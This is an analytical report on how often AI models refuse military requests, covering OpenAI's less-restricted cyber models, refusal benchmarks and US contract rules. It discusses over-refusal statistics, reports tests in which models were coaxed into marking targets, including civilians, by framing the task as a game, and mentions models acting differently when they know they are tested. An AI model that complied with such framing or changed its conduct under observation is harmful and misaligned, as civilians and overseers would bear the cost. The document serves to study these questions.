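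If an analyst asked for the airstrike ranking and the model supplied it, monitoring would be too late to stop that answer but could stop later ones. Mistakenly suspending an officer also has wider effects than mistakenly refusing a request, because the officer loses the model for shipping forms as well as for targeting.

### How OpenAI made a model refuse less for vetted users

OpenAI's work with cybersecurity staff is the best public example of a developer deliberately reducing refusals for professionals. Defenders need to do many things that attackers do. For example, they may write a program that exploits a flaw to check that a repair works. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models.

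OpenAI started a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. The programme verified people's identities and reduced the safeguards that got in the way of security work. In April, OpenAI added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a further-trained version of its main model. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says this version "lowers the refusal boundary for legitimate cybersecurity work".

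By May there were three levels of access, and OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares the responses to one request at different levels. A user asks for a working demonstration of a published flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. On the ordinary service, either a classifier blocks the chat or the model gives a safe completion, such as a scanner that finds vulnerable versions. A user with trusted access gets the working demonstration. OpenAI describes trusted access mainly as fewer refusals by classifiers. But a looser classifier can't by itself turn the model's partial answer into a full one, so OpenAI may also have told the model that the user was a verified defender.

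The user then asks the model to try the attack on a live website. With trusted access, the ordinary model now deflects, offering only to help check systems that the user owns. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI trained mainly to be more permissive, writes the attack program and tests it on a local copy of the site. To train a model this way, a developer typically collects requests that professionals are allowed to make and rewards complete answers where it used to reward refusals.

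In August OpenAI reorganised the access levels under the name Daybreak and published figures that separate the effect of the classifiers from that of training. Its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version completed a set of requests about advanced attacks, including ways to bypass a login or gain extra privileges on a computer.

| Version | What OpenAI had changed | Requests completed |
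|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | Nothing | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue access | Removed the runtime screening of cyber requests | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Trained the earlier GPT-5.5 to be more permissive | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Trained GPT-5.6 Sol to refuse less and to do specialised cyber tasks | 95.0% |

Removing the screening made almost no difference, because the model itself still refused. Only further training produced a large change. OpenAI chose the test requests, probably ones that its ordinary model was likely to refuse, so the figures understate how much the screening matters in everyday security work. OpenAI says elsewhere in the announcement that its screening can block legitimate defensive work. The measure also covers only whether the model responded, not how good the response was.

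If military questions are like these cyber requests, the Pentagon would gain little from a contract that only relaxed the filters, and a Mission Model would need its own training. The cyber releases give a rough idea of how long that takes. GPT-5.5-Cyber appeared two weeks after GPT-5.5 and still failed to complete over 40% of the requests on the later test. GPT-5.6-Cyber appeared about a month after GPT-5.6 Sol and completed nearly all of them. A first attempt in a new field might well take longer, because OpenAI had presumably started work on the cyber models before the ordinary ones came out, and it had learned from security researchers' complaints about the earlier version.

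The boundary also moved from one release to the next. In May OpenAI said its safeguards would continue to block credential theft under trusted access. In August it said GPT-5.6-Cyber would write code to get past a Mac's password-store prompts and read a browser's saved cookies, and presented this as an improvement over GPT-5.5-Cyber, which had refused. Security testers have legitimate reasons to want such code, but thieves could use it to take over accounts. The difference is whether the computer's owner has agreed, which the model cannot reliably check.

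OpenAI therefore relies on checking the customer. For Daybreak it requires identity verification and legal attestations, restricts use to approved purposes and monitors that use. Since September 2026 individual users have also needed a hardware security key, a physical device that makes an account harder to steal. In April OpenAI warned that it might limit its permissive models where it couldn't see how people used them, such as for customers whose data it doesn't keep. It would have the same difficulty on a classified military network, because few of its staff are allowed to look inside. OpenAI uses employees with security clearances to address this.

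Anthropic's Claude Gov models, made for government customers, are a closer match for the Pentagon's request, but much less has been published about them. Reason's *Pentagon Awards up to $200 Million to AI Companies*, citing The Verge, reports that they have "looser guardrails" and that Anthropic had not disclosed their modified constitutions, the written principles on which the company trains Claude. If Reason is right that the constitutions differ, Anthropic changed the rules and the training for these customers, which goes further than relaxing a filter. "Looser" could mean anything from summarising classified reports more readily to helping choose targets.

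The cyber programme also complicates OpenAI's position. In February 2026 OpenAI said it was unwilling to remove "key technical safeguards" to improve performance on national security work. Six months later it stopped screening approved defenders' cyber requests at runtime and sold them a model that seldom refused. OpenAI can reply that it replaced those safeguards with checks on the customer, but the Pentagon could offer to accept similar checks.

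### Side effects of training for fewer refusals

Training a model to refuse less in one field might also make it less capable, or more willing to help with harmful requests in fields the developer didn't mean to change.

OpenAI's capability results are mixed. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into working attacks and at judging how serious newly found flaws were. It did worse on a test that combined finding flaws with reporting them, and OpenAI believes this is because it sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports. On a harder test of developing attacks, Sol did best within the standard limit of 300 steps, but the gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber for skill and permissiveness together, so nobody can tell from these scores which training caused the weaker reports.

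FitzGerald and colleagues sharply reduced refusals in a small military model and measured an average relative drop of 2% on other military tasks. That drop is modest, though the loss on a particular task could be larger. They altered the finished model directly, without retraining it, but recommend deeper specialised training for anyone who wants a military model with no refusals.

It is harder to establish whether a model trained to refuse less in cybersecurity will also refuse less in other areas. OpenAI acknowledges in general terms that models can apply what they learn in training to new situations in ways their developers didn't intend. A model that has learned to answer verified security testers might have become more permissive only about cybersecurity, or it might have learned to trust anyone who asks. One could test this by giving GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber the same requests about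 poisons or explosives and comparing their refusals. The results OpenAI published at the August launch cover only cybersecurity. It promised a system card with further evaluations, and warned that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks "whether from misuse or misalignment", where misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. OpenAI also said it was prioritizing alignment training and testing for later Daybreak releases, so it evidently took the possibility of misalignment seriously.

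GPT-6 Astra refused less and improved on safety, which is some evidence that fewer refusals don't always mean less safety. OpenAI achieved this by making the model better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. But a Mission Model would have to answer some requests that really are about killing people, and getting better at telling requests apart would not make those harmless.

In a military model, the most worrying spread would be to uses that OpenAI's contract forbids. A model trained to rank airstrike targets without objection might also become more likely to pick out Americans from a spreadsheet of phone locations. OpenAI would need to test for this after every round of training, using realistic requests that don't state their purpose. Even a clean result would leave some doubt. A September 2026 revision to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautioned that an absence of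 observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting, and that readers should also consider the company's findings on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested.

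## How refusal is measured on military questions

In early 2026, FitzGerald and colleagues at EdgeRunner AI published the most detailed public test of how often AI models refuse military questions. They tested 31 public models and three military ones on three sets of questions. OpenAI's models refused nearly every question in the hardest set, but one of those models refused none in another test that year. Most of that difference comes from the choice of questions, so a contract for a minimal refusal rate depends heavily on who chooses the questions.

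### The three sets of questions

US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 questions without help from AI. The researchers wanted questions that soldiers would really ask, that come up fairly often, and that current models would probably refuse. Because of that last requirement, a high refusal rate on the veterans' set mainly confirms that they could guess what a model would refuse, and is weak evidence of how often models refuse questions in soldiers' ordinary work.

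The researchers added two larger sets of questions written by AI models. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b wrote the first set, which has 1,047 questions on 62 subjects, from aircraft maintenance to nuclear strategy. For the second, models from Meta, Google and Microsoft wrote variations on the veterans' questions and then scored the results, and the researchers kept the best 1,500.

The 1,047 questions are less trustworthy than the others. Many contain made-up terms or leave out essential information. One asks for the weaknesses of "the carrier's electromagnetic warfare suite" without naming the carrier. The researchers acknowledge this. They also describe the questions as legitimate, yet they asked gpt-oss-120b for requests that an aligned assistant "should refuse", and gave classified details and harmful capabilities as examples. They later used the same model to filter out questions about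 illegal activities, but some refusals of the remaining questions may still have been correct.

### Sorting the replies

The study sorts replies into five outcomes: the model answers, refuses, deflects by giving only a generic reply or changing the subject, declines because it lacks the information, or returns a blank. A blank probably means that a runtime classifier stopped the reply.

A program first searches each reply for about 60 words and phrases that often accompany refusals. The list includes "sorry" and "I can't", but also common words such as "safe", "legal" and "danger". If the program finds none of them, the reply counts as an answer. If it finds any, another AI model, called the judge, reads the reply and picks the outcome.

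FitzGerald and colleagues also tried using the judge alone. It marked many complete answers as refusals, apparently because the violent content triggered its own safety training and it misinterpreted its task. Adding the word search reduces that error but introduces a smaller one. A vague reply that contains none of the 60 phrases counts as an answer, so a model that deflects smoothly could score better than it should.

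Three judge models agreed with one another in 98.6% to 99.4% of cases, and the researchers conclude that the choice of judge hardly matters. However, this agreement doesn't show that the judgments are correct. The researchers checked samples by hand while developing the method, and say they would like to compare the judges with human labels in future work.

### Results on the veterans' questions

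The table gives the outcomes for six of the models on the veterans' 221 questions, as percentages.

| Model | Answered | Refused | Deflected | Lacked information | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7 | 25.8 | 6.2 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 58.1 | 41.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2 | 45.1 | 12.8 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 16.6 | 83.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
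| GPT-5.2 | 4.2 | 95.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| EdgeRunner 20B | 3.0 | 96.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, refused least of the 34 models tested. The six OpenAI models were near the other extreme, and even the most permissive, GPT-4.1, refused 87.3%. Only Amazon's Nova models were comparably strict. The version of GPT-5.2 in the test dates from 11 December 2025, eight weeks before OpenAI and the government signed the form for P00003. If the Pentagon's drafters had tried OpenAI's latest model on questions like these, they would have had an obvious reason to ask for fewer refusals.

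GPT-5.2's low deflection rate is surprising because OpenAI had adopted safe completion by then. The model may have refused these questions outright, or it may have written replies such as "I can't help with that, but here is some background", which the judge counted as refusals.

A refusal rate alone can also be a poor measure of how useful a model is. Claude 4.5 Sonnet refused 33.5% of the questions and EdgeRunner Medium, another of the company's military models, refused 33.8%. But EdgeRunner Medium answered 63.7% and Claude only 46.6%, mostly because many of Claude's other replies were blank or deflected the question.

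Grok 4.1 Fast refused 83% of the time when it reasoned before replying and 42% of the time when it didn't. The researchers don't explain the difference, but reasoning may give a model more opportunity to notice that a question touches on one of its rules. xAI could honestly quote either rate for what most customers would regard as one product.

According to *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025), the company EdgeRunner made its 20B model by training OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites, and the model matched or exceeded GPT-5 on tests of combat arms, combat medicine, cyber operations and general military knowledge. But the training had almost no effect on refusals, which were already at 97.0% of the veterans' questions for the original gpt-oss-20b. EdgeRunner Medium, which the company built on a model from the French firm Mistral, refused far less often. The starting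 model seems to matter more for refusals than the military material a developer adds later.

The same model could not have scored so well on those knowledge tests if it had refused most of the questions. It evidently answers many military questions but refuses a particular kind.

FitzGerald and colleagues altered EdgeRunner 20B to refuse less. Its answer rate on the veterans' questions rose by 66.5 points, and its performance on other military tasks fell by 2%. When they raised the answer rate to 93%, performance on those other tasks fell by about 14%.

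### How reliable the figures are

With 221 questions, chance can noticeably affect a model's measured refusal rate. If the questions were a random sample from a large pool, the usual 95% margin of error would be 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the refusal rate and n the number of questions. For a rate near 50%, that gives 1.96 × √(0.25/221), or about 6.6 percentage points either way. Claude 4.5 Opus's true rate could then lie anywhere from about 38% to 52%, too wide a range to rank it confidently against Grok without reasoning, at 41.6%. The margin is smaller for rates near 0% or 100%. For GPT-5.2 it is under three points, so chance can't explain the gap between GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek R1.

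However, the questions are not a random sample, and the formula does not account for how the results could change with different questions. The study's other two question sets give some idea of how large that change could be.

| Model | Refused, veterans' 221 | Refused, 1,500 variations | Refused, 1,047 AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.2% | 80.5% | 89.7% |
| Command R+ | 80.8% | 30.1% | 27.6% |
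| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 41.6% | 27.4% | 84.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 25.8% | 8.9% | 24.1% |

Every model in the study refused the 1,047 AI-written variations less often than the veterans' original questions, possibly because the AI models that wrote the variations softened the wording. Command R+, from the Canadian company Cohere, refused about twice as often as Grok on the original questions but only a third as often on the variations. A buyer who wanted the model that refused less would choose differently depending on the question set.

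EdgeRunner also has a commercial interest in the result. Defense One (2026) describes the company as a veteran-founded startup and reports that in April it released WarClaw, an AI agent for military users, as part of a trend away from large general models. A table in which the best-known models refuse most of what soldiers ask is good advertising for a company that sells specialized military AI. However, the researchers published a very poor result for their own 20B model, which makes it less likely that they adjusted the test to favor the company.

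The company keeps the veterans' questions private for national security reasons, although US service members and civil servants may ask to audit them. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether a particular refusal was sensible. The scoring counts every refusal as a failure, because FitzGerald and colleagues treat every question in the veterans' set as legitimate. A model that answered everything would get a perfect score. That fits their view that a closed military model should refuse nothing, but it makes the test a poor guide for a buyer who wants a model that still refuses some requests.

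Developers have also replaced most of the tested models. GPT-5.2 is several releases behind GPT-6 Astra, and the researchers used commercial services, not the versions on the Pentagon's own networks. The results best describe the commercial models the Pentagon could buy around the time of the disputed clause.

### The same model at 95% and at 2%

A model can refuse nearly all of a selected set of questions but very few requests overall. Suppose that staff at a military headquarters send a model 10,000 requests in a month. Of these, 200 are sensitive in the way the veterans' questions are, and the model refuses 95% of them, or 190. It also refuses 0.1% of the other 9,800, or about 10. In total, it refuses about 200 of the 10,000 requests, or 2%.

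Both figures are accurate, so OpenAI could cite the 2% as evidence that its model hardly ever refuses, even if a targeting officer found it useless because of the 95%. If the headquarters did more targeting and 2,000 of its 10,000 requests were sensitive, the overall refusal rate would rise to about 19% with no change to the model.

Models that behave very differently can also have the same overall refusal rate. A model that refused half of the 200 sensitive requests and 1% of the ordinary ones would refuse 198 in all, again about 2%. It would be much more useful to the targeting officer but would refuse ordinary requests ten times as often. A developer could lower the overall rate by persuading people to use the model for more routine work. Another 10,000 requests about shipping and leave forms would nearly halve it if the model refused almost none of them.

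### Other tests of models on military questions

Two other tests from 2026 support the idea that models rarely refuse most military questions. One, *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026), tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, the rules of engagement and the military's ethics regulation. One question describes a strike that would probably kill 15 civilians and asks what limits apply. The correct answer is that the expected harm must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and that the attackers must take feasible precautions.

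No model refused more than 1.7% of the questions. GPT-5 Mini refused none, although it had refused 94.7% of the veterans' questions in EdgeRunner's test. DeepSeek R1 refused 1.3%, compared with 25.8% of the veterans' questions. GPT-5 Mini therefore refused more often than DeepSeek R1 on EdgeRunner's test but less often on this one.

The multiple-choice format explains much of this. A model can choose an option without helping anyone do anything, and Johns and colleagues reviewed their questions by hand to remove violent content, so that keywords would not trigger refusals. They also counted any reply that did not match one of the options as a refusal, so some of DeepSeek's seven refusals may have been formatting mistakes. A few refusals were real. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 8B each refused questions about when troops may fire, and the researchers suspect that terms such as "engage" and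 "hostile intent" caused these refusals.

The other test was an oral examination at the US Army War College, which trains senior officers. Faculty gave the college's own final assessment to ChatGPT 5.2 and models from Google, Anthropic and xAI, and no examiner failed any of them. A model that refused 95% of the questions would surely have failed, so the professors' questions about strategy evidently didn't trigger refusals as often as the veterans' questions did.

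The evidence on newer models raises the opposite concern, that they comply too readily. In *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), the independent testing company Vals AI asked models to find people and targets in drone and satellite images. The models usually complied and often targeted civilians. The tests covered 14 models from eight developers, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026). Terrill's *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* (2026) reports that about half of the commercial models identified targets at the first request, and almost all did so once the testers told them it was for a game.

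In the published extracts, GPT-6 Astra kept listing the positions of further targets, even though the exercise showed it an image of the aftermath following 20 of its reports. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, identified people lying on the ground in one such image and wrote in its reasoning, "Must not overthink safety." Vals AI did not measure how accurately the models would find targets in a real operation, and a model may well behave differently if a scene seems artificial. But the results fit poorly with OpenAI's statement that its tools refuse uses that cross the company's red lines, including directing autonomous weapons.

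GPT-6 Astra is a newer model, but the task had also changed from answering a soldier's typed question to marking positions on an image. The results therefore don't show that OpenAI's models went from refusing 95% of military requests to refusing few of them within a year. A model may refuse to discuss a strike but still carry out one narrow step of it when that step looks like image labelling, and a test made up only of typed questions would miss this.

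*Testing the Limits*, which Dorsey (2026) wrote with a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, gives another reason to test such steps. It argues that companies' red lines focus on extreme cases, such as weapons with no human involvement, and draw attention away from the tools the companies are helping to build now, which help people select, prioritize and validate targets.

### Counting both kinds of mistake

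A model can refuse a request it should have answered, which researchers call over-refusal, or answer one it should have refused. A refusal rate on legitimate questions measures only the first mistake.

Researchers developed tests of over-refusal for civilian models several years ago. The best known, XSTest, contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts (*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, 2026). A safe prompt might ask how to kill a frozen computer program. OR-Bench applies the same idea to 80,000 prompts. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) gave six recent models prompts from several of these tests and found that most models now score near the maximum on the classic sets. If the Pentagon's clause had relied on one of these tests, OpenAI could probably have met it without changing anything.

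Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured how often 21 open models wrongly refused harmless requests and how often they gave unsafe replies to toxic ones. The two rates had almost no correlation (−0.03), so models that refused more harmless requests were not generally safer. On OR-Bench, DeepSeek-R1-7B wrongly refused only 0.26% of harmless requests but gave unsafe replies to 29.71% of toxic ones. Qwen-2.5-7B also seldom refused harmless requests (0.80%), but it gave unsafe replies to only 0.16% of toxic ones. Airavata, a model for Indian users, did badly on both measures, wrongly refusing 40.70% of harmless requests and giving unsafe replies to 11.70% of toxic ones.

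Qwen and DeepSeek would both satisfy a clause that required only minimal refusal rates on legitimate work. Qwen distinguishes legitimate requests from others, whereas DeepSeek answers a large share of all requests, legitimate or not. These are small, older models tested on civilian prompts, so the percentages don't apply to a military model. But nothing suggests that the Pentagon could tell from a low refusal rate which kind of model it had bought.

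Biologists have the closest thing to the test a military buyer would need. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions. The versions are worded much the same, but the target protein changes from a harmless human protein, to one from a dangerous germ such as tuberculosis, to one from a toxin or a germ under the strictest controls. The benchmark also includes 15 requests that any model should refuse. Comparing a model's responses across the three versions shows whether it reacts to the actual risk or just to the type of task.

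The 19 models refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of the same prompts. Weidener and colleagues used a statistic called Youden's J to compare how well the models discriminated. Here it is roughly the share of high-risk requests a model refuses minus the share of harmless ones it refuses. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, but ranked only seventh by overall refusal rate. Three models failed to refuse even the 15 requests that every model should have refused. Half of the 18 leading models often hedged but still helped with the riskiest tasks, which doesn't show up in a simple count of refusals.

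A military version might ask a model to rank possible strike targets, with an ammunition depot in one prompt, a bridge used by both soldiers and civilians in the next, and a working hospital in the last. The model should help with the depot, raise the question of civilian harm with the bridge, and refuse the hospital unless the request gives facts that would remove its legal protection. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) already uses measures of this kind, counting how often a model picks civilian targets and how often it picks targets with both civilian and military uses.

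Wrongful compliance is harder to score than refusal. Al Hasan and Biswas used two AI judges, which produced very similar figures for over-refusal but substantially different ones for harmful compliance. Whether a strike plan is lawful can depend on a single fact about who is in the building. A military test would need lawyers and experienced officers to review at least a sample of the answers.

### What a measurable clause would contain

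The drafters would need to set separate limits for different kinds of request before either side could check whether a model met the requirement for "minimal refusal rates". A single overall rate can hide large differences in how often the model refuses each kind.

| Requests in the test | How many | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample of what users really ask | 3,000 | Model fails to answer at most 1% |
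| Sensitive requests that military lawyers have approved | 500 | Model fails to answer at most 10% |
| Requests that the law or the contract forbids | 500 | Model complies with at most 1% |

"Fails to answer" would have to include deflections and blank replies as well as refusals. The two sides would probably treat a lack of information separately, since a model that has no information about a new missile's range should say so. But somebody would have to check that the model wasn't falsely claiming to lack information to avoid a subject.

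The number of questions limits how strict the clause can be. If a model answered all 221 of the veterans' questions, its true refusal rate on such questions could still be as high as about 1.4%, by the same 95% standard. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take roughly 3,000 questions with no refusals. A model that failed on five of 500 questions might have a true failure rate of about 2%. The clause would therefore have to specify whether the limit applies to the test score or to the true rate, because a model can pass the test by luck.

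It would also have to fix the test conditions. Grok's results show that the reasoning setting can double the refusal rate, and the instructions a model receives at deployment can change it even more. Weidener and colleagues gave five models a subset of their biology prompts with four alternative instructions. Refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 points for Anthropic's models, but by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the others. In the main test, they also gave each model every prompt five times, since a model may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time.

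Telling a model that it is taking a test can also change the result. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) found that every model in its experiment became less warlike when the researchers told it they were testing its alignment. Testers who want to know how a model treats officers should give it the instructions it would get at a real headquarters, without mentioning a test. They should also repeat the test whenever OpenAI supplies a new version.

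The hardest problem may be deciding who keeps the test questions. If OpenAI has them, it can train the model to pass without changing how it treats similar requests. If only the Pentagon has them, OpenAI can't check whether the requests in the sensitive set are lawful. An outside tester could hold the questions for both sides. In July 2026, Vals AI's *Vals Public Sector* announced a partnership with the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and Virginia Tech's National Security Institute to explore rigorous ways of evaluating military AI. Such a group would still need staff with security clearances and a sample of real requests, which only the Pentagon can provide.

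## Government rules on AI vendors' restrictions

A government that wants fewer refusals can ask an AI company to sign a contract that permits every lawful use, to keep its own policies from causing refusals, or to train the model differently. An officer who wants help prioritizing drone strike targets may need all three, because a filter or the model itself can still block a request that the contract permits.

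In 2026 the Trump administration made it general policy that Pentagon contracts permit every lawful use of a vendor's AI. The government's main civilian buying agency proposed banning refusals based on a company's own policies, but dropped the proposal after contractors objected. None of the main public policy documents requires companies to retrain their models to refuse fewer military requests, so the Pentagon staff who drafted the Mission Models definition were asking for more than published policy required.

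### The Hegseth memo

Hegseth set the Pentagon's policy in an AI strategy memo issued on 9 January 2026. It was one of three coordinated memos issued that day, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026).

Most of the six-page memo is about speed. Hegseth wanted the newest models in military use within 30 days of their public release. He also ordered a "Barrier Removal Board" to meet monthly, with the power to waive any requirement not set by statute. He considered moving too slowly more dangerous than "imperfect alignment".

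The 30-day target leaves little time to make a military version. OpenAI released its latest permissive cyber models two weeks to about a month after the ordinary ones. To meet the target with a military version, OpenAI would have to start work on it before the public release. It could also deliver the ordinary model first and replace it later.

Near the end of the memo, Hegseth barred models whose ideological "tuning" interferes with objectively truthful answers, and gave the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office 90 days to set benchmarks for objectivity. He also wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". To achieve this, he ordered the department to add standard "any lawful use" language to every contract for AI services within 180 days.

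Under a contract term that permits any lawful use, an officer could ask the model to rank targets for a lawful purpose without breaching the contract, but the model could still refuse. Defense One interprets the term to mean that AI has to meet the same legal standard the Pentagon applies to force in general, not a higher one.

Hegseth's phrase about models free from usage policy constraints is more ambiguous. A usage policy is normally a document whose constraints the parties can remove by changing the contract. But OpenAI also trains its models to follow rules it writes for them, so a Pentagon official could reasonably regard a trained refusal as a usage policy built into the product. Hegseth's only order on the subject concerned contract language. His ban on "tuning" does deal with training, but it is about ideology, and a model that declines to rank targets has not given an untruthful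 answer.

The memo may have prompted the Mission Models wording, since OpenAI and the government signed the form for P00003 four weeks later. Someone who read the memo and then tried an OpenAI model on military questions might have realised that a permissive contract would not be enough, and asked for low refusal rates as well. This is a guess, and the two sides may have been discussing the task before January.

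Hegseth's memo assigned the standard language to the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, although Defense One named the under secretary for research and engineering. The mistake is understandable, because Hegseth gave the research and engineering office other work in the memo, including the Barrier Removal Board, and Sam Altman dealt with its head over OpenAI's classified agreement. The acquisition office is responsible for the department's general buying rules, so Hegseth evidently wanted a term for all AI contracts, not just for deals with a few leading companies.

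The 180 days ended on 8 July 2026, and it is unclear whether the acquisition office met the deadline. An undated LexBlog article describes the language as "not yet publicly released". Without waiting for a standard clause, the Pentagon made "all lawful uses" a condition for joining GenAI.mil, and OpenAI's February agreement for the classified networks permits "all lawful purposes".

A standard clause might not have applied to OpenAI's main deal anyway. Hegseth's order covers contracts through which the department "procures" AI services, but that deal is an other transaction agreement for a prototype, which falls outside the ordinary procurement rules. Negotiators would probably have had to add the clause themselves.

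### A ban on refusals in civilian contracts

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for many federal agencies, published a draft contract clause for AI systems on 6 March 2026. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government a licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". Under the draft, the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" on the basis of the vendor's "discretionary policies". GSA added that this did not require anyone to retrain the model or alter its weights.

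The draft appeared a week after the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic failed, and Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* discusses it in that context. The clause would have covered purchases through GSA by any eligible agency, but not OpenAI's prototype agreement, which the Pentagon made directly.

Suppose a customs officer asks a commercial model how smugglers hide fentanyl inside car doors, and a runtime classifier blocks the question. The vendor chose to impose that block and can exempt the officer's agency without changing the model, so the clause would have required the exemption. It would also have required the vendor to remove a system message that told the model to avoid discussing drugs. If the model itself refused, the vendor could add an instruction explaining that the users were federal customs staff. If the model still refused, the vendor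 would not have had to retrain it.

The clause would therefore have removed the layers around the model and left its trained refusals in place. Removing the runtime screening made almost no difference in OpenAI's cyber tests, which suggests that the clause would have achieved little on difficult subjects. It might have helped more with everyday work, where filters sometimes block harmless requests that the model would have answered.

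The ban on refusals and the exception for retraining are also hard to reconcile. OpenAI trains its models to follow rules it chooses, so a trained refusal is arguably based on a discretionary policy. On that reading, the system would break the clause every time it refused, yet the vendor would have no duty to retrain it, which is the only change that would stop the refusals. The government could perhaps suspend the system or ask for a more permissive model that the vendor already sold. Vendors would have argued that the exception exempts trained refusals from the ban, and the draft does not settle the question.

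The agency would also have to decide which policies are discretionary. A refusal to produce child abuse images follows from a legal prohibition, while a refusal to write campaign messages aimed at a particular voter is probably the vendor's choice. A refusal to identify a stranger from a photograph might be due partly to state privacy laws and partly to the vendor's legal caution. The reason is seldom clear from the model's reply, so the agency would have to ask the vendor, which would have an interest in describing its rule as a legal obligation.

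Other parts of the draft would have affected how vendors control misuse. Vendor staff could have looked at government data only when strictly necessary to provide the service or respond to an incident. This would have made it harder for a company that had removed a classifier for an agency to check afterwards how the agency was using the model. However, the draft would also have required contractors to notify the government within seven days of identifying a change that materially weakened the system's safety guardrails.

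The draft also gave companies little reason to offer retraining voluntarily. The government would own any model that a vendor customised for it under the contract, and the vendor could not offer that version to anyone else without written permission. OpenAI sells its permissive cyber models to many approved customers, which helps to pay for the extra training and testing. It could not have done this with a model developed under the clause without that permission.

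According to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026), the industry's main objections were that the clause covered almost any AI tool contractors used, banned foreign components (including open-source ones), and gave the government an unlimited licence. Contractors also objected to GSA's informal way of making the rule. The three lawyers' firm had warned in March that the licence and the refusal ban would cause serious practical problems for contractors who relied on commercial AI platforms.

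Many of those contractors don't develop AI. A consulting firm that uses ChatGPT to prepare a report for an agency can't control when ChatGPT refuses, but the draft made the firm responsible for OpenAI's compliance. An agency and a contractor could agree to change the refusal ban in an individual order, so a firm with enough bargaining power might have avoided it.

GSA postponed the clause and published a revised version on 17 June, without the refusal ban or the licence for any lawful purpose. Under the new text, the government could use a system only for the purposes in its contract, and would get only the commercially available features it needed for those purposes. An agency that bought ordinary ChatGPT would get its usual refusals too. The Pentagon's request to OpenAI was almost the opposite, because it concerned models designed for one kind of customer.

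At the same time, GSA strengthened its demand for political neutrality. The March draft required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to keep their systems truthful and free of ideological bias. The June version requires them to ensure that their systems meet this standard, and lists ways bias might enter, including the choice of training data, fine-tuning and system prompts. So GSA was willing to regulate how companies train their models when the concern was ideology. The neutrality requirement could still affect some refusals. Pullin and colleagues advise contractors to check how their systems handle politically sensitive questions and to discuss built-in moderation with their AI suppliers.

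GSA accepted comments on the June text until 3 August 2026, so the final wording may differ. Pullin and colleagues expected the agency to add the clause to existing contracts through a mass modification.

### The presidential memorandum

On 5 June 2026 Trump issued a memorandum on AI for the military and intelligence agencies, replacing one from the Biden administration. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) addresses the danger that a company could switch off or alter an AI system during a mission. Trump ordered agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" a system that personnel depend on, or "materially modify" one without the government's knowledge and approval.

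Whether this restricts refusals depends mainly on when the company acts. If a model already refuses certain requests when the Pentagon accepts it, officers can discover this in testing, and the company has not taken anything away. But if OpenAI later makes a classifier stricter, and an analyst can no longer get an answer to a question they ask every morning, OpenAI has arguably degraded the system and would at least need approval for the change.

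The same rule would prevent a company from quietly loosening its safeguards, but it could also delay urgent repairs. If an outsider found a jailbreak, OpenAI would want to fix it within hours, and a slow approval process would leave the system exposed. The parties could avoid the delay by agreeing in advance which emergency changes OpenAI may make.

Trump's order is about a company's power over a whole system that people depend on. A Pentagon negotiator might argue that it also covers individual refusals, because each one prevents a use. That reading seems too broad, since a refusal affects only one request. Even on the narrower reading, the order is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's "full discretion" over its safety stack on the classified networks.

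The memorandum requires AI systems to be "steerable", which is the closest it comes to a demand about training. It defines steerability as "the ability to shape the internal behavior of a system" to pursue given objectives. When a model refuses is part of its behaviour, so an agency could cite this requirement when asking a company to train a model to refuse either less or more. Trump also allowed agencies to customise AI when a commercial product doesn't suit their security or mission needs. A Mission Model would therefore be compatible with the memorandum, but the memorandum does not require one.

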